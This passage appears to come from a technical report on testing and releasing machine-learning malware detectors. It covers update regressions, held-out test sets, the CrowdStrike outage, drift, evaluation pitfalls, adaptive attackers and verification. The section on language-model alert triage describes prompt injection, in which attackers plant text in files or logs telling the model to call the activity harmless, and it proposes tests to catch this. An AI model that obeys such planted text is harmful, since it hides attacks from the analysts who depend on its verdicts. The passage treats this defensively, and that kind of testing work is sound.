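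A new model may also flag clean files that the old one passed. CrowdStrike calls such a file a surprise false positive if it was already present on a customer's computers. If a company sets each model's threshold to flag the same share of a fixed set of clean files, the new model must start flagging one file for every file it stops flagging. CrowdStrike tried a training method that keeps the ranking of files by score closer to the old model's. The method made small gains in two experiments, each a single comparison. Surprise false positives fell from 32 to 26 in one and from 59 to 53 in the other, but malware detections also fell, by seven and six respectively.

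A release rule for version 8 could have three conditions:

1. On files that neither model has trained on, version 8 catches at least as much malware as version 7 at the same false-positive rate.
2. Version 8 loses no file from a short list of malware that customers are currently meeting, and flags no program from a list of widely used software.
3. In every malware family with enough test files, lost detections stay below a set limit, such as 5%.

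Version 8 meets the first condition but fails the third because of the trojan. A stricter rule that allowed no lost detections would block nearly every release, judging by the rates Ghiani and colleagues measured.

The comparison should include the generated copies as well as the originals. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an updated model can also lose robustness on individual inputs. The new model may still catch the original file but miss an altered copy that the old model caught.

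### Training on past failures

To repair version 8, the company adds the 90 missed trojan files and some generated copies to the training data, then trains version 8.1. The new model catches all of them. This shows that the training worked, but it is poor evidence that the model will catch other files from the family.

Krisiloff's experiment measured the correction of known mistakes separately from accuracy on new files. One model, retrained by adding new decision trees to the old ones, correctly classified 84% of the previously misclassified files that Krisiloff had put into its training data. Its accuracy was 99.34% on later files, which were not in its training data. It also made 113 new errors, compared with 246 for the model trained from scratch. Krisiloff used real files, but this separation is even more important for generated files, since thousands of them may come from one seed.

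All generated copies of one seed file should go into either the training set or the test set, rather than being split at random. If 400 copies of a trojan go into training and 100 copies made with the same edits go into the test set, the test files are near-duplicates of the training files. A second generator should supply some of the test files, because the PDF detectors that Tong and colleagues retrained on one tool's output often failed against another's. Files that earlier versions missed are still worth testing at every release. Passing these tests is little evidence that the product will catch new malware, but developers need to know if version 9 misses a file that version 8.1 learned to catch.

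A test set can also lose its independence when developers use it to choose between models, even if it never enters the training data. Suppose they train 20 candidate models, each of which would catch 98% of malware in the long run, and test them all on the same 1,000 malicious files. If the models' errors are independent, the best candidate will typically score about 98.8%, so reporting that score overstates how much malware the released model will catch.

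One safeguard is to keep three collections of files. Developers can study every file in the first. They can run models on the second, but a separate team holds its files and labels, logs each run and returns only totals. Nobody uses the third until the company has chosen a model. Developers also need to examine individual lost detections, which the totals don't identify. When the separate team reveals which files failed, it should move those files to the first collection and add new ones to the second.

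Testing by outside laboratories is a documented example of this separation. Microsoft has required members of its programme for antivirus companies to be certified by an independent tester every year. A company that releases models more than once a year still needs its own protected tests.

### Bugs in the surrounding code

A well-trained model can give a wrong verdict because of a bug in the code around it. Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Summoning Demons*, looked for such bugs with the fuzzer AFL. AFL reports only crashes, so their method, steered fuzzing, added code that crashed the program whenever it gave a wrong answer. The method also hid ordinary parsing crashes from the fuzzer, so that the search concentrated on wrong answers.

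The team started with a photograph in which OpenCV, a widely used image library, found a face. After 10.1 million alterations, the fuzzer produced a picture in which OpenCV found no face, although another viewer still showed one. A fault in how OpenCV drew the image caused the error, so retraining the face detector would have been the wrong fix.

Another target was Malheur, which groups malware samples by their behaviour. It used a separate library to unpack archives, and a flaw in that library let a damaged archive run an attacker's code. A flaw in Malheur itself let one malicious archive overwrite the features of other files in memory. A tester who checked only how the model handled the malicious archive would have missed the resulting errors on the other files.

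Stevens and colleagues found seven bugs across four projects and could exploit six of them. They found one by reading the code because AFL did not work with Python. Three bugs received CVE numbers, all because they let an attacker run code or crash the program. The bugs that only caused wrong predictions or groupings received none, and maintainers marked many of them "won't fix". Seven bugs are too few to show how common such faults are, but a security company has good reason to treat a parsing bug as a vulnerability if it hides malware, even if nothing crashes.

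### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update from CrowdStrike caused more than 8 million Windows systems to restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The faulty update contained rules for recognising suspicious behaviour, which the company describes as separate from its AI detection. The company's product also contains machine-learning models, but none of them misclassified anything in this incident.

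CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch introduced that February. A definition file specified 21 inputs for a new type of rule, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. This caused no trouble for months because every rule of that type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. One of two new rules released on 19 July required a specific value for that input. When the program tried to read it, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

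Several checks had missed the mismatch. The automated tests used 12 cases, all of which accepted any value for the 21st input. A separate validation program examined the new rules, but it also assumed that 21 inputs would be available. The company had stress-tested the rule type with one example and had not run each new rule in the program that would interpret it. It then released the rules without a staged rollout, so a crash on the first few computers could not stop the update from reaching the others.

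CrowdStrike says it responded by checking the number of inputs both when it builds the program and when the program runs. It says it also added staged deployment, tests of each new rule, and tests with specific values for every field. It hired two outside firms to review the code.

The validator was the oracle in this pipeline, and it was built on the same false assumption as the file it was checking. Higher detection rates or more neuron coverage would not have exposed the fault. A company should therefore run the complete update, including rules and settings that contain no new program code, on real machines before release.

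### Staged rollout and rollback

Three months after the outage, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and an Australian partner published guidance on releasing software, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) linked to the CrowdStrike failure. *Safe Software Deployment* (CISA, 2024) recommends that a manufacturer use an update internally first, then release it to a small canary group of customers, and then to more customers. It also recommends that staff have written limits for acceptable error rates, a way to stop the release in an emergency and a plan for returning to the previous version. It advises them to study near misses too, which would include the trojan failure the company found in version 8 before release.

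This guidance covers software in general, so a company still has to decide which detector errors should stop a release. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) made gradual, monitored updates a requirement for security companies in its partner programme. Genians and WatchGuard's *Microsoft AMDR* describe their own practices with reference to that programme. Genians normally validates a new product version for at least one to two months, while most of its customers receive new detection patterns after a two-day delay.

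Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes a similar division. Monthly software updates for its Defender product go first to Microsoft's own devices, and staff watch for false positives and other problems before each wider release. Detection updates can go out several times a day, too often for that process, so they follow a faster staged rollout. They change only components outside the core of the operating system, which makes an error less likely to crash the computer.

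Suppose the company offers version 8.1 to 10,000 of its million customer devices, and the model wrongly flags a program installed on one device in 5,000. There is an 86% chance that at least one of those 10,000 devices has the program. A missed trojan is harder to notice, because nobody receives an alert. The company could run version 7 silently on the same devices and investigate files that the two versions classify differently.

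If version 8.1 turns out to block an important program and the company rolls back to version 7, customers lose the detections that version 8.1 added. Elastic ships lists of known files with its model to correct individual mistakes. Such a list could preserve some of those detections after a rollback, but only for exact copies of the listed files.

### When the tool is a language model

Some security teams are trying language models for alert triage, which means deciding whether to close an alert or pass it to an analyst. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common designs for these triage systems on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack. Each system could search the surrounding logs but could not see the correct labels. The designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 attack alerts.

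Letting a model review its own answers made its verdicts less accurate. In review, one design corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Many errors followed searches that returned no records. In such cases, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of attack alerts, although the model may simply have searched in the wrong place.

The team then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. However, the team had based the system on its study of failures on the same alerts, so the test was not independent. The test was also easy because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones. Escalating every alert from those two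 rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts.

A language model can also answer the same question differently on another run. If a tool wrongly closes a particular attack alert one time in ten, a single test run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Testers need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a system that records an identifier, a verdict and a confidence score for every run, so testers can compare runs. When the model changes, testers should compare how often each version gets an alert right, since one changed answer may be due to chance.

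Some test runs produce no usable verdict. *HESP* (2026), a study of triage agents, counts timeouts and malformed answers as failures and reports missed attacks separately from false escalations. Suppose a tool escalates 80 of 100 attack alerts, closes 5 and times out on 15. Its miss rate is 5.9% if the tester ignores the timeouts and 20% if the tester counts them as misses. The HESP team also fixed its hypotheses and analysis before each study began, which makes it harder to choose a favourable measure afterwards.

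An attacker can also write text into a file or log entry that tells the model to call the activity harmless. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) cites earlier research showing that applications built on language models blur the boundary between data and instructions. *ALIBI* (2026), which concerns attacks on language models that analyse malware, cites a 2025 Check Point Research report of a malware prototype that contained such instructions. Testers can check for this weakness with the metamorphic relation that adding text addressed to the model should not turn a malicious verdict into a benign one. They should also check whether the text makes the tool take any action it shouldn't, such as deleting an alert, and should run these tests without access to live systems.

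Finally, a supplier may replace the model behind the tool. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small, downloadable language models. On one set of programming problems, the new model in each of five updates failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old one had solved. No single signal reliably predicted which answers would get worse. The study did not include security tasks, but it gives a team reason to repeat all its tests after every model change.

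Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky items back to the old model. That requires the supplier to keep the old model available, and the signals they studied depend on internal data that users of closed models cannot see. A team that rents a model can instead ask for a fixed version and record which version gave each verdict. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the team can run a small protected set of alerts every day and stop closing alerts automatically when the results shift.

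## What automated testing cannot establish

Suppose version 8.1 of the company's detector passes every release test, including one in which 10,000 clean programs produce no false alarm. The true false-positive rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance that n independent files produce no alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for large n,

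p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 files the bound is 0.03%. A service that scans 10 million clean files a day could therefore still raise 3,000 false alarms a day.

### Why generated files cannot make up the numbers

To show that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company needs to test about 300,000 clean files without a false alarm. If one file causes a false alarm, the company needs to test about 474,000.

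A generator can produce 300,000 files quickly, for example by making 100 altered copies of each of 3,000 clean programs. But if the detector always gives copies of the same program the same verdict, the test has only 3,000 independent results, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. Partial dependence also reduces the effective sample size. With m copies per program and a correlation of ρ between their verdicts, n files are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the 300,000 files are equivalent to about 5,900, which gives a bound of about 1 in 2,000.

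Using more seed programs reduces the dependence, but the bound still applies only to the population the files came from. Half of a generator's output might be obfuscated installers, even if they are only 0.1% of what customers run. The tester could weight each kind of file by how common it is in real use, but finding those weights requires a sample of the files customers run, which the generated files were supposed to replace. Generated inputs are better suited to showing that a particular error exists, since one valid file is enough.

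### Drift and the age of a test

Even a random sample of customers' files comes from the past. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters for Android malware. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid. Their main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate.

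Researchers often use tenfold cross-validation, which splits the files at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. The detectors Drebin and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83 with this method. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

Random splitting inflates the score because malware comes in families. A family that first appeared in 2016 will usually have members in both the training and the test data, so the model is trained on relatives of the files it must classify. A detector released at the end of 2014 could not have been trained on that family.

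Unrealistic class proportions can hide the problem. With 90% malware in both the training and test data, the two detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 even when the team kept the apps in date order. But a rule that labels every app malicious would score 0.95 on such a test set, compared with 0.18 on one with 10% malware.

Pendlebury and colleagues therefore propose three constraints:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
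2. The benign and malicious files in each test period must come from the same period. Otherwise the model may separate them by age, for instance by whether they use a recent Android function.
3. The share of malware in the test data must be close to the share in real use. The team chose 10% for Android, where estimates ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

They also propose a measure of performance over time, the area under time (AUT). The tester calculates a score such as F1 for each of N periods, usually months, and then

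AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ (Pₖ + Pₖ₊₁)/2,

where Pₖ is the score in period k and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. A detector that stayed perfect throughout would have an AUT of 1.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin scored 0.85 in cross-validation, but when trained on apps from 2014, its area under time (AUT) over the next 48 months was 0.50. Its AUT was 0.75 in the first three months and 0.14 in the last three. Most errors were missed malware, with 13,251 false negatives and 3,201 false positives.

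The longer period also overturned the original study's finding that a neural network was more robust to drift than the older methods. In the extended study, the network scored higher than Drebin over the first 24 months (0.64 to 0.61), but the two were nearly equal over all 48 months, at 0.49 for the network and 0.50 for Drebin.

Security companies don't leave a detector unchanged for four years, so these figures overstate the decline customers would see. Kan and colleagues also found less drift in Windows programs and PDFs. Still, a detector's score should be reported with the date of the test, and a release test can't show how soon the score will go out of date.

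More recent data show that retraining helps but does not solve the problem. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) assembled 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025 for *McNdroid*. A decision-tree model trained on apps from 2013 averaged an F1 score of 91.6% on apps from 2014, 40.3% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 35.7% on later ones, with large differences between years. Another method, which selected 400 apps a month to be labelled and used for retraining, scored 87.0% and 70.5% in the two later periods. The two methods use different models, so not all of the difference comes from retraining.

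*Beyond the TESSERACT* found that following all three constraints is not enough. Five detectors consistently scored higher on one dataset than on another, although both obeyed the constraints and the test covered the same years. Scores also depended on the training year. On one dataset, the detector MalScan had an AUT of 0.42 when trained on 2015 and tested on 2016, but 0.83 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. It beat Drebin when trained on 2017 and lost to it in every other year. *Beyond the TESSERACT* recommends reporting the mean and spread over several training years.

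The source of the apps had an even larger effect. When benign apps came from Google Play and malware from other stores, the five detectors had F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.94. When the team swapped the stores in the test data, no detector scored above 0.09, because the models had mostly learned to recognise the store. The team also surveyed existing Android datasets and found that 95% broke at least three of the study's recommendations.

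Developers can look for signs of drift after release. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) lists several methods, including two that withhold verdicts when the model's confidence is low. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) tracked the stability of the link between important features and labels, and found that drops in stability often came with drops in F1, though the relationship was not one-to-one. A stable reading therefore does not guarantee that the detector still works.

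### Ten pitfalls in the experiments themselves

Drift is one of several reasons a detector can look better in a test than it is. In Arp and colleagues' study of 30 papers, two reviewers checked each paper for the following ten pitfalls.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the system will meet |
| Label inaccuracy | Some of the "correct" answers are wrong or unstable |
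| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns an accident of the dataset |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings on the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | The study leaves out simple or established alternatives |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen score hides errors that matter in use |
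| Base-rate fallacy | Readers of the score forget how rare attacks are |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tries the system under realistic conditions |
| Inappropriate threat model | The evaluation ignores attacks on the model itself |

Arp and colleagues found sampling bias at least partly present in 90% of the papers they reviewed and data snooping in 73%. Unsuitable threat models, lab-only evaluations and unsuitable performance measures each affected more than half. The papers discussed the problem in only 22% of the cases the reviewers found. Arp and colleagues stress that all of these respected papers made valuable contributions.

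In one of several experiments to measure the damage, the team trained detectors on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. When they took the malware from Google Play instead, the detection rate of a model using Drebin's features fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address of Google's store.

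*Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, a shorter version of the study, describes similar problems outside malware detection. VulDeePecker, a neural network that detects vulnerabilities in source code, caught 81.8% of them at a false-positive rate of 2.9%, while a linear model with about one-eighteenth as many parameters caught 96.3% at the same rate. The network had been relying on brackets, commas and particular buffer sizes. Its preprocessing also replaced numbers with generic symbols, so in some cases it lacked the information needed to determine whether data would overflow a buffer.

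In another experiment, two systems that identify a program's author lost 48% of their accuracy when the team removed unused template code from the test files. The programmers, all entrants in a coding competition, had pasted the same templates into every answer.

Automation can prevent some of these faults. A release pipeline can block training on files newer than the test data, or lock the threshold before testing starts. But a generator that altered the Google Play apps would probably have left the store's address in most copies. A coverage tool would have counted those copies as normal tests, so someone has to check why the detector is right as well as how often.

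### Flaws in intrusion-detection data

Researchers often test intrusion detectors on attacks staged in a laboratory, because real attack traffic is hard to obtain. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* examined a 119-minute recording from a network of three PCs and nine other connected devices. A simulated infection begins after 74 minutes, and all the normal traffic seems to stop at the same moment. Kitsune, a detector that computes 115 features for each packet and feeds them to a set of neural networks, does well on this recording, but at low false-positive rates a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window does better.

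Labels in these datasets are also often unreliable. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), researchers commonly label traffic by the time of an attack and the addresses of the attacker and victim, so harmless traffic between the same machines can be mislabeled. The survey also found incorrect timestamps, packets out of order and undocumented gaps in recordings. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites an analysis of seven popular benchmarks that found six recurring design flaws, including inaccurate labels and ambiguous ground truth. These flaws correlated strongly with poor performance in operational networks.

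Cleaning the data can leave very few examples of some attacks to test on. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) used a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, one of the most popular benchmarks, and removed duplicates and records with conflicting labels. Of the 1,715,197 network-flow records that remained, only 104 were web attacks, and 32 of those went into the test set. Even if a detector caught all 32, and they were a random sample of web attacks, it could still miss up to 9% of such attacks at the 95% confidence level. Only 11 Heartbleed records remained, and the study left that attack out.

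### Attackers who adapt

The 3/n bound assumes that inputs are drawn at random, but an attacker chooses them deliberately. Suppose a detector misses one in a million of the working variants that a generator can make. A tester who tries 300,000 random variants has a 74% chance of finding none that the detector misses. An attacker who has a copy of the product and tries three million has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and can then use it against every customer. A guided search would need far fewer attempts.

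Testing against a collection of known attacks puts no bound on the chance that the next attack will succeed, because nobody can say how likely it is to resemble them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine image-recognition defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted for publication. Some defences make the usual gradient searches fail without removing the errors those searches look for. The researchers used three new techniques designed for this situation and got past seven of the nine.

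The PDF detectors retrained on one tool's output had the same weakness, and they failed against a second tool. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an adversary who targets the particular system, and giving the tester full access to it where possible. This is a more demanding test than replaying old attacks, but failing to find a successful attack is still weak evidence that the system is secure.

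### What real attackers do

Testers could spend unlimited effort on imagined attackers, so it helps to know what real ones do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that research has concentrated on the wrong attacks. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% ran their experiments on images, only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and one in five tested a real system.

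For comparison, the team examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. The attackers had used simple tricks that required no gradient: 25 pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurred logo and 20 used cropping.

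The sample excludes any page that the detector confidently labelled benign, because such a page would never have reached the researchers. They also acknowledge that no one can tell for certain from a finished page how the attacker made it. But methods that take little effort evidently work, so attackers have little reason to use harder ones.

A real product is also harder to attack than a single model. At Facebook, a spam post has to get past checks for automated behaviour, for fake or stolen accounts and for unusual activity before a model judges its content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible.

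Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries to the detector, which can mislead because it leaves out human work. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning pair used 320 queries and finished on day 42, while a contestant working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners spent part of that time waiting to see how their rivals did, so the difference in work was smaller than the dates suggest.

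*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to intrusion detection. Outsiders lack access to the model's gradients, the features constrain one another, and most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit.

The argument implies that a test team should first try the simple edits attackers already make, and should test them against the complete product. The Cylance bypass used such an edit, only adding content to malware. Gradient searches still deserve some time, because a developer has access that an attacker lacks and can run them in seconds. When a search finds a weakness, the team can check whether a simple edit exploits it too. The argument depends on how much effort attacks take, so its conclusion could change if better tools made sophisticated attacks easy.

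### Formal verification as an alternative

Testing tries some inputs, whereas formal verification proves a statement about all inputs in a defined region. For a detector, the usual statement is local robustness. If x is the feature list of a known malicious file, the detector must classify as malicious every list in which each feature is within ε of its value in x.

For a linear model, a short calculation can prove that small changes to a file's features will not change the verdict. Suppose the model scores a malicious file at 0.95, the threshold is 0.80, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 2.5. If each feature can change by at most 0.05, the score can fall by at most 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125, to 0.825. That is still above the threshold, so the verdict stays the same for every combination of feature values within these limits. No number of tests could show this, because there are infinitely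 many combinations.

In *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) applied verification tools to neural networks that classify malware. One tool, NNV, checks whether the verdict stays the same for every input in a permitted region. It first tries 500 random points in the region, and if any of them changes the verdict, the property is false. Otherwise it calculates, layer by layer, a set that is certain to contain every output the network could produce. If every output in that set gives the correct verdict, the property is proved. If some do not, the answer may be "unknown", because the set can include outputs the network would never produce.

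The malware detectors in this study were very small. Each took 2,381 features, and the largest had a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. The smallest PDF network that Pei and colleagues built had 402 neurons.

A larger problem is that ε may have little to do with malware. Some features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a file has a debug section, and Robinette and colleagues point out that a small numerical change to one of these means nothing in the original file. Other features have enormous ranges, so the same ε can be trivial for one feature and huge for another. The team therefore set the permitted changes by feature type.

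An attacker also does not have to stay within ε. In the linear example, suppose one feature counts a kind of harmless content and has a weight of −0.02. Adding ten such items lowers the score by 0.2, to 0.75, and the file gets through. The proof is still correct, but it covers only small changes to the feature list, and the attacker made a large one without altering the harmful behaviour.

Some guarantees cover changes that are closer to real edits. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* compares several, including DRSM, a 2023 method that covers changes to one continuous stretch of bytes. DRSM classifies separate windows of the file and takes a vote. If 15 of 20 windows vote "malicious", a change that touches at most four of them cannot reverse the result. The guarantee does not cover changes to more windows. Another method in the comparison applies to PDF features, so a developer has to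 match each certificate to the edits that attackers can make.

Verification also requires someone to write down the property to prove. *AutoSpec* (2024) describes the need for handwritten specifications as a limit on current verification methods and offers a way to generate them automatically. A developer of a malware detector wants to prove that every harmful program gets a malicious verdict, but nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". Verification therefore has the same test-oracle problem as testing. A proof about the model also doesn't cover faults in the file parser that supplies its features.

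### What better evidence would cost

Computing time is the most obvious constraint. Kan and colleagues estimated that extracting Drebin's features from all of the more than 22 million apps in the AndroZoo collection would take almost three years on their three servers, so they used about 1% of the apps.

Labels take more work to obtain, though the amount differs between false positives and false negatives. To check a false-positive rate on 300,000 files from real use, analysts need to examine only the files that the detector flags. If 300 of the files are previously unnoticed malware, and the detector flags them all along with three harmless files, analysts have 303 alarms to examine. At half an hour each, this takes about 150 hours, or roughly a month of one analyst's time.

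A detector raises no alarm when it misses malware. In the earlier example of a million files, analysts who randomly checked files the detector had judged benign would find about one missed file per 100,000 checked. At half an hour per file, finding one would take about 50,000 hours, or 25 years of work for one person. In practice, companies estimate their miss rate from malware that somebody has already found, so their estimates are subject to the same problems of sampling and drift.

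A company can reduce the work by checking only the files its detector scores as uncertain, as the phishing company did. Even at two minutes a page, that company's 9,174 uncertain pages would occupy about two analysts full time for the month. This method also finds only errors near the threshold, so it misses malware that the detector labels benign with high confidence.
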